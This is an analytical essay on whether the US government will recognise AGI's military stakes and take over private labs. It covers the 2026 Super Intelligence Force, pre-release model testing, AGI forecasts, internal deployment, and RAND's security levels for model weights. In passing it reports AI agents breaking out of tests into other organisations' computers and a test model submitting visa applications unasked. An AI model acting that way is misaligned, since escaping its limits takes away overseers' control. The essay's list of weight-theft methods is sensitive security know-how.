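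The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is better evidence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

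The seniority of the task force's members suggests that the president considers the subject important, but its reported charter is mostly about protecting the country from AI, not about winning wars with it. The charter covers biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. It also raises the question of whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The task force must report on civil liberties and on the harm that excessive regulation might do. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) focuses on that last concern.

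The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force would commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, so the study could cover weapons. The task force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael will design the system for labs to warn the government about hacks and other failures.

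The Super Intelligence Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Yet the meeting covered no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), and the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The nearest parallel in the history of the atomic bomb is the uranium committee's first meeting in October 1939, more than two years before the all-out effort to build the bomb.

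Clayton also leads a group that oversees the accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a form of self-regulation. iDNES.cz (2026) lists the commitments: strong internal controls to monitor what the models can do, internal teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

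On 3 December, members of the force met the companies and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee. The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to the accord, but the commitments are not legally binding.

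The White House also repeated its view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This statement is hard to interpret because a government with a decisive codebreaking tool would have good reason to say the same.

### Early access to unreleased models

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of a civilian standards agency, test major new models before their release. In June 2026, Trump gave the intelligence agencies a much larger part in such tests. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks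 foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose.

This is the closest Washington has publicly come to recognising AI's military stakes. A spy agency now judges unreleased commercial models by a secret standard because of what they could do to computer networks. But developers provide access voluntarily, and the order rules out using that access to create a licensing system. Trump also settled for a month, down from the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

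The order's stated purpose is defensive. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The NSA might also use its month to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, and it wouldn't tell anyone if it did. Still, the plan to share these models with community banks suggests that the government doesn't expect one of them to decide a war.

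### Coercion and the refusal to slow down

The United States has coerced AI companies too. In 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over terms of use, and the government issued an order against the company's models that June. Neither put officials in charge of the company's research.

The longest-running example is the US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most capable closed models for the first time. Trump's officials dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American suppliers. This argument makes sense in a commercial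 rivalry lasting decades, but much less if the chips could give China a decisive weapon within a few years.

The force has no clear power to coerce anyone. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not explain what powers it would have, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce lasting protections. Bessent dismissed AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist and wants the industry to police itself, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and says nobody can put the brakes on AI.

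Trump's refusal to slow down is consistent with recognising the military stakes, because a president who thought AGI would decide the next war would also want the United States to build it first. Clayton reasons this way when he warns that "the risk of not being first is high". Trusting developers to police themselves is harder to reconcile with recognising those stakes, because anyone who thought that one stolen file could undo the American nuclear deterrent would want more than a promise from the people guarding it.

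Officials may believe that AGI will be decisive and that leaving private labs alone is the fastest way to win. In that case, the premise that governments recognise the stakes would be true, but this recognition would make a takeover less likely.

### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, as frightened officials asked whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

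| Prediction | His date | Position in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | An advisory commission recommended one in 2024 | Came early, with little effect |
| The mood turns sombre | 2026 or 2027 | Officials study serious risks, but the president is cheerful | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Some form of government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | No project directs frontier research | Open until the end of 2028 |

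The White House has so far been more upbeat than "sombre". At the September meeting with executives, Trump said the country had "a very big lead" and called this "a very positive thing". The public is gloomier. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cites, 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. But the backlash is mainly about jobs and electricity prices, so it could push the government into regulating AI for reasons unrelated to Aschenbrenner's argument.

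A defender could point to the Genesis Mission as some form of government AGI project. But Aschenbrenner's more specific predictions, such as a merger of the leading labs, have not come true so far. Because he expects the change to come suddenly, its absence in 2026 counts only slightly against him.

The force's report, due in February 2027, should be more informative than any speech. If it recommends a legal duty to report breaches, that would be a step towards government control short of takeover. If it recommends classifying the labs' training methods, or giving an agency authority over what they train, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look considerably more plausible.

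### China and the United Kingdom

The same grades give quite different results abroad.

| Grade | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | A 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Government warnings about catastrophic risks since 2023 |
| Organisation and money | State investment funds and a campaign to spread AI through industry | A national institute that tests frontier models |
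| Privileged access | Compulsory security assessments before many public launches | Tests before release, by agreement with the labs |
| Coercive acts | Licensing of public services and pressure on researchers not to travel | None that directs frontier research |

China scores higher than the United States on access and coercion, but mostly for political reasons. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion have had to pass a government security assessment, which checks what the services will say about politics. The assessment gives officials an early look at new products, but it doesn't show that they expect AI to be a decisive weapon. Travel restrictions are more suggestive of that expectation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United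 States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Yet China's largest public AI programme, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, aims to get AI into factories, schools and hospitals, as a government would do with a general-purpose technology.

The United Kingdom has good access to leading AI models but little power to compel their developers. It founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute has tested leading American models before their release, but only because the companies agreed. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, then repeatedly put off the bill. Britain also has less to take over. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a British order to hand over its models would start a dispute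 with Washington.

### Whether the argument creates the recognition it predicts

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of national survival that justifies exceptional measures. The size of a danger doesn't determine whether it gets this treatment. The US government responded with two wars to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, but it responds to around 40,000 road deaths each year with speed limits and seat belts. According to securitisation theory, extraordinary measures become possible only after someone with authority presents a threat as existential and an audience accepts this.

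In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that threaten all of humanity. He looked at ten cases, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. Great powers sometimes cooperated, as they did over the ozone hole. More often they failed to, because each came to see the issue as a threat to its own nation and put competition ahead of restraint. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan collapsed because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States had one.

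Critics of Aschenbrenner use this history to argue that his essay helps cause the race he claims only to predict. If officials accept that the United States must beat China to superintelligence, they will start a crash programme. China will see it and start its own, and each government can then cite the other's programme as proof that the race was real. A pause or a joint international project, which might have been possible earlier, becomes much harder to propose.

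If officials recognise AGI's stakes because they have read Aschenbrenner or heard the same case from lab executives, their agreement is not independent evidence that he is right. The Commission made its recommendation only five months after the essays appeared. That timing is a reason not to count the essays and the recommendation as separate confirmations, though it doesn't prove that the essays influenced the Commission, which had been warning about Chinese technology for two decades.

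The best reply to this critique is that the stakes may be real even if describing them is an attempt at securitisation. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was such an attempt, and its warning about the bomb was correct. Likewise, the critique gives no reason to doubt that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. It is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's claim that he is merely describing events, but a weaker one to his recommendation, which depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be.

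The critique may also give the essay too much credit. Two and a half years later, Washington has responded mainly with voluntary agreements, and a senior cabinet member calls the gravest warnings alarmist. The United States has not yet taken exceptional measures over AGI research, despite talk of national survival. According to iDNES.cz, Trump and Xi have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are needed, which is closer to the cooperation that Sears's work favours.

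### Common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake talk of economic competition for belief in a decisive weapon. In The Tribune's report, Trump calls AI "much bigger than the Internet" and speaks of "unbelievable growth for our country". One way to check such a statement is to replace "AI" with "shale gas". If the sentence still makes sense, it is probably about the economy.

Fear of losing control of AI is also different from belief in its military value. A government that worries about a model hacking hospitals has a good reason to regulate the developer, even if it doesn't think that whoever owns the model could defeat Russia. Most of the Super Intelligence Force's work is about hazards such as hacking.

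Clayton's job makes the force look more military than it is. He runs the intelligence agencies, but he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. He expects AI oversight to develop along the lines of the Federal Reserve and his old agency.

Military publications can mislead in the same way. Zweibelson opens his article with a scenario in which the Supreme Court lets the government seize AI companies and, in 2027, Washington uses emergency powers to take control of OpenAI. The Marine Corps' university press published the article, but the scenario is one scholar's fiction and does not commit the Marine Corps to any position.

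A government could recognise AGI's stakes without saying so publicly. The public knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project until August 1945, and most members of Congress had voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. Some recognition could be equally well hidden today, especially inside the NSA. But a project on the scale Aschenbrenner predicts would be harder to conceal, because several hundred well-known researchers would have to leave their companies for a secure site and Congress would have to provide trillions of dollars.

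## Judging whether recognition can come before a private lab reaches AGI

A government that recognises AGI's military stakes still needs time to act on them. The state will be in control when AGI arrives only if

R + C < A

- R is the date of recognition. We can estimate it by choosing a credible warning and adding a recognition lag from an earlier technology.
- C is the time between deciding to take control and having it. Past government projects and seizures give a rough idea.
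- A is the date on which a private lab first has AGI. Outsiders can only forecast it, and the lab may not announce it at once.

The atomic bomb suggests that C is about a year, because Roosevelt approved the full plan about a year after the all-out effort began in December 1941. A government can take legal possession much faster. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry overnight to prevent a strike. But he left the companies' presidents running the mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president could probably take legal possession of a lab just as fast. Directing its research would take longer, because the state would need secure buildings, vetted staff and officials who understood the work.

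Aschenbrenner's dates narrowly satisfy the condition. In Situational Awareness, the government project is under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. The "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress he expects once AI automates AI research, follows in 2028 or 2029. He is sure the state will step in but unsure when. If it waits until the very end, he thinks, spies will already have stolen the model weights.

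### Applying the atomic bomb's 26 months

The American government took almost 26 months to get from Einstein's letter to an all-out effort. The same lag would end in January 2027 if it began in November 2024, when a congressional advisory commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would end in December 2028 if it began in October 2026, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. If taking control took another year, these dates would move to January 2028 and December 2029.

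The earlier count already looks wrong, because it is December 2026 and Washington shows no sign of starting an all-out effort next month. Either the commission's recommendation was not the kind of warning from which to count the lag, or the lag is longer than 26 months this time.

The lag could also be much shorter. Once Vannevar Bush had the British report on the bomb, the United States committed itself in under five months. If the task force's report in February 2027 had the same effect, the United States would commit itself by July 2027 and have control by July 2028. But the report would have to be as specific and persuasive as the British one.

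### When AGI might arrive

OpenAI has set the most concrete date, but what it expects to have by then has changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company could plausibly have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). By June 2026, he and his chief scientist were more cautious. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026), they wrote that AI might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. In September, OpenAI again promised an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

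Such a system might not be AGI, since it could be excellent at machine learning and poor at law or medicine. But it may matter more than AGI for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he thinks automated AI research leads to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published one of the earliest dates for very powerful AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites the group's 2025 work as expecting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Dario Amodei's phrase for such AI, by June 2027. The group's April 2026 update estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year.

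In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, expected a "weakly general" AGI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weakly general system has to pass a short conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The general system has to pass a tougher two-hour conversation test, answer questions across many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. Both forecasts are for the date when someone publicly announces such a system, so a lab that kept its AGI secret would not count.

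The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 using a stricter definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would see only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

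| Forecast | Date | State control in January 2028 | State control in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (2025), "country of geniuses" | June 2027 | 7 months late | 30 months late |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 2 months early | 21 months late |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 7 months early | 16 months late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Almost 5 years early | Almost 3 years early |
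| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | More than 20 years early | About 20 years early |

A "country of geniuses" would be at least AGI, so if the June 2027 forecast is right, the state would be late on either count. OpenAI's automated researcher and Metaculus's weakly general system could fall well short of AGI, so the state could be late for them and still be in time for AGI. The argument that recognition would come too late depends on trusting the shorter forecasts, and OpenAI has an interest in sounding close to success.

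The company did announce on schedule, in September 2026, that it had met the first of its goals, an "automated research intern", but it judged its own success. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, by its own estimate, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at only 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system this unreliable is less impressive than the announcement makes it sound.

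The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so a government would be unwise to base its plans on 2050.

### What could hide AGI from a government

A lab will have its best model before anyone else can use it. Stix and colleagues, who work mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect labs to keep more of their best systems for use only within the company ("internal deployment"), possibly for good. An AI that does research helps its owner build a better one, so selling it would help rivals do the same. A government that judged progress by the models on sale would then be judging by outdated technology.

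Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why models used only by a lab's own employees are hard to see from outside. Outsiders learn about a model on sale from customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, none of which exist for an internal model. An internal model may also be more capable, because labs often remove the refusals for their own staff and let the model run code or start training runs. And with no release date, engineers can keep changing it without reaching a point where anyone has to reassess it.

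Regulators must know a system exists before they can demand information about it, and often only the developer can tell them.

Officials also rely on each lab to measure how much of its research AI does. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

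OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding jobs, the agents would complete 52 percent of them at the success rates above. If researchers learned to send 70 monitoring jobs for every 30 coding jobs, the agents would complete almost 63 percent with no improvement in the model.

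The output figures show much less acceleration than the input figures. By October, each OpenAI researcher was using 5.7 agent workdays a day, about 11 times as many as in May. Yet the company's models have improved only a little faster than the general trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many AI tests. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. New models take months to train, so the extra work may not have affected the results yet.

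A survey of OpenAI's research staff also suggests a moderate speed-up. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This gain is large but far below the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner assumes, and the estimate is based on answers to a hypothetical question.

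A lab has reason to overstate its figures to impress investors, or to understate them to keep regulators calm. OpenAI itself wants the law to require every lab to report such figures.

Faster research would also mean more progress during each delay, so a government's knowledge of a lab could be badly out of date within three months. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical lab whose previous model doubled or tripled the speed of its research and whose new one multiplies it by ten. At ten times today's pace, the three months between quarterly reports would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day review would bring more than three years' worth, and a 26-month lag almost 22.

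### What officials can see now

Wasil and colleagues list several ways for the US government to detect a sudden acceleration: regular interviews with lab employees, tests of models, compulsory reports, whistleblowers, and monitoring of public posts. They also recommend placing government inspectors inside the labs, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. Much of their account of compulsory reporting is now out of date because it relied on an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

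Testing has expanded since then, giving officials a better view of the models than the public has. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. By then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow tests in classified settings. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that labs often supply versions with fewer safeguards.

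The agreements are voluntary, however, and centre on models that a lab plans to release. A lab could keep AGI for its own research and not plan a release. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the NSA, which helps run a separate testing programme, wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The White House finished the rules for that programme the same month but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rules cover models that never leave the lab.

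State laws reach further into the labs. Kwon and Casper compare the main ones with European rules and a federal bill.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" are undefined | Confidential quarterly summaries, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, with the same vague terms | Similar summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
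| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, with an exception for pure research | A general safety framework, and serious incidents |
| Federal AI risk evaluation bill (2025) | Not in practice, since penalties apply only after release | Code and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

Neither state has an independent way to check what a company reports. The summaries also go to state officials, who don't run the country's defence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes making such reports more useful by having labs cover what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. Capabilities and use matter most for detecting AGI, so the Pentagon would learn very little from a summary in which a company said only that the risks were under control.

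Still, AGI probably wouldn't stay completely hidden for long. Hundreds of employees would know about it, and the NSA can learn things that nobody reports to it. Officials are more likely to hear reports they don't believe, or conflicting ones, than to hear nothing.

### If recognition comes late

Aschenbrenner thinks a state that recognised AGI's military stakes late would still take over its developers. If a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, he writes, "of course the Feds would step in". Wasil and colleagues broadly agree. In their scenario, the government halts the work and secures the model weights within 48 hours. They think the United States would then probably nationalise AI development, though they call this speculation. Acting within 48 hours would require a plan, and when they wrote in 2024, the government's national preparedness report did not mention AI risks.

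The contrary view is that a lab with AGI could bargain with the government. The Trump administration's dealings with Anthropic in early 2026 give this view some support. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to Mythos, its powerful hacking model. The administration had no specific legal authority to block the model, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. The White House's main leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. In a separate dispute, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March, but Anthropic kept operating, and a judge called the designation "Orwellian", as Tom's Hardware reports.

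These episodes show that a lab can resist a government that wants better terms. They are weaker evidence that a lab could resist a government that believes the country's survival is at stake. A data centre can't move, it needs a great deal of electricity, and police can enter it. In a direct confrontation soon after a lab reached AGI, the state would almost certainly take control of the building.

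A government that seized a lab might struggle to use the lab's technology. OpenAI's researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, credited humans with all the main ideas behind the company's two latest models. If a government took over OpenAI today and lost its staff, it would have a working model but few people who could build the next one. The US government has also made replacements harder to hire. It chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run its testing centre, then pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic.

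Aschenbrenner answers this in a footnote, where he writes that AI will have mostly replaced the labs' employees by the time superintelligence arrives. If so, the state would not need many of them, but neither would the lab's chief executive, who could give orders to a superintelligent system without worrying that staff might refuse. The state's dependence on staff is therefore a better objection to a takeover in the next year or two than to one after superintelligence.

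A very late takeover might fail. Aschenbrenner argues that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. If that is true, the same executive could plausibly refuse to hand the system over, so "of course" is too strong. The best reply is that a lab with a new superintelligence has no army, and most weapons take a long time to build, so a takeover would probably succeed if the government acted within weeks. If the lab has had the system secretly for a year, and can use it to hack or to persuade officials, the outcome is much less certain.

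Most executives would probably rather make a deal than fight. A lab could offer the government exclusive military use of its technology, and accept guards and inspectors, in return for keeping control of its research. A frightened government that lacked the staff to run the lab would have good reasons to agree.

### If AGI has no clear date

AI may improve so unevenly that nobody can say exactly when AGI arrived. OpenAI's agents already do some research jobs well and others badly. A future system might match a good physicist long before it can remember last month's work or run a project unsupervised. Metaculus's forecasts for its two definitions of AGI are more than four years apart.

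In that case, A is a period of years, and the state could be early by one definition and late by another. To keep the condition testable, a forecaster should fix a threshold in advance, such as a lab's agents completing 90 percent of week-long research tasks without help, as measured by an outside tester. This threshold suits Aschenbrenner's argument better than a general definition of AGI, because he expects the decisive lead to come from automating research.

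If AGI arrives gradually, officials will have more time and more warnings, but they may never get the shock that Aschenbrenner expects to trigger a takeover. They could respond to each new model with slightly stronger measures than they took for the last one. Washington did something like this with Mythos. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the administration was reportedly considering compulsory reviews of models before release because of Mythos, but the order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary.

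## Judging whether private firms can secure and contain such systems

Aschenbrenner says private firms can't keep their model weights or research secrets from a determined foreign state. Even if he is right, security justifies a takeover only if private labs would still be too vulnerable with government help, and a state project would protect the secrets better. There is good evidence that firms can't protect them alone, but much less evidence that the state would do better. Firms have also had trouble containing their models. In 2026, their AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

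### How a state could steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Thieves can exploit software flaws, trick staff out of their passwords or find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. They can tamper with a supplier's products, pick up signals that leak from equipment, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. The most extreme methods are an armed break-in and a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. A lab has to guard against all of them, because even excellent encryption won't stop a bribed engineer who can already read the file.

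RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, a second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, sweeps for hidden devices |
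| SL4 | Standard operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Aschenbrenner's premise is about SL5, since a state that thought a model could decide a war would make stealing it a top priority. At this level, a lab keeps its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when customers are using the model. Guards accompany everyone who enters and inspect their devices. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets, so in practice staff need security clearances. The lab disables most communication in the hardware itself, proves mathematically that key components work as designed, and adds electronic noise to hide leaking signals. It makes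 its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source.

SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security. If a spy had an even chance of getting past each one, the chance of getting past all eight would be about 0.4 percent. But an employee whose job already takes them past five layers would have a 12.5 percent chance of getting past the remaining three.

The size of the weights helps defenders. RAND says they run to terabytes, so a lab can make them slow to copy by limiting transfer speeds. Copying out a two-terabyte file would take 23 days at one megabyte a second, compared with about half an hour at a gigabyte a second. The experts disagreed about whether a lab could impose such limits without severely disrupting its own work.

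RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that firms can't do it alone. But some of the experts RAND consulted thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone. If the first group is right, a takeover would not solve the problem, because a government project would lose its weights too.

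Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. An isolated network does little to prevent such leaks, because engineers can remember ideas and repeat them elsewhere.

### How secure the labs are now

The labs publish too little for outsiders to assign them a security level with much confidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, puts leading developers at roughly SL3, enough to stop criminals but not states. This is one commentator's estimate, though the labs' own statements are consistent with it.

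Anthropic adopted stricter security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). "Level 3" is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The company did not claim these measures would stop a state programme that specifically targeted it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that all frontier developers reach roughly SL4 once AI can automate the work of a top research team. The goal at that stage is that stolen weights should not help even attackers backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. But SL4, as RAND defines it, stops only those states' standard operations, so it may be too low for that goal. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendation unilaterally, though it has research projects under way that aim for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers.

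Competition explains much of this reluctance. If one lab slows down to build an isolated network, its less careful rivals pull ahead. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that real assurance would take SL5 but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt it alone. This argument supports a rule that binds every lab, but it doesn't show that the state has to run any of them.

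Labs also have trouble controlling who uses their models. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They could reach one of those models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says nobody took any weights, and it cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out. It could do so because the model was still on its own computers, but it could not have switched off a stolen copy.

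### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging the company's San Francisco office. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Prosecutors charged the engineer, a Saudi national, with trying to intercept conversations, and they allege that he planned to plant more devices. His lawyer says he will fight the charges, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

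OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. It is also unclear whether he was allegedly acting for himself, another company or a government. Asianet Newsable notes that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned about espionage but did not call the case state-sponsored.

The FBI's complaint identifies the device, which OpenAI described as sophisticated, as an off-the-shelf circuit board that sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. If the allegations are true, an insider needed very little money to put at risk the kind of secrets that RAND considers hardest to protect. The room had no security camera when the engineer allegedly installed the device.

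However, OpenAI's own search team found the recorder about two days after someone planted it. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) describes how the company then gradually restricted the engineer's access and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. The state provided investigators and the power of arrest without directing any of the company's research. But we can infer little from one discovery about how many other devices or spies a lab has missed.

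### The government's record of keeping secrets

Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project even though it had fences, armed guards and censored mail, and most of its workers knew only what their own jobs required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following January. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

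A similar theft could do more damage today. The Soviets had the design in 1945 but still needed four years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips.

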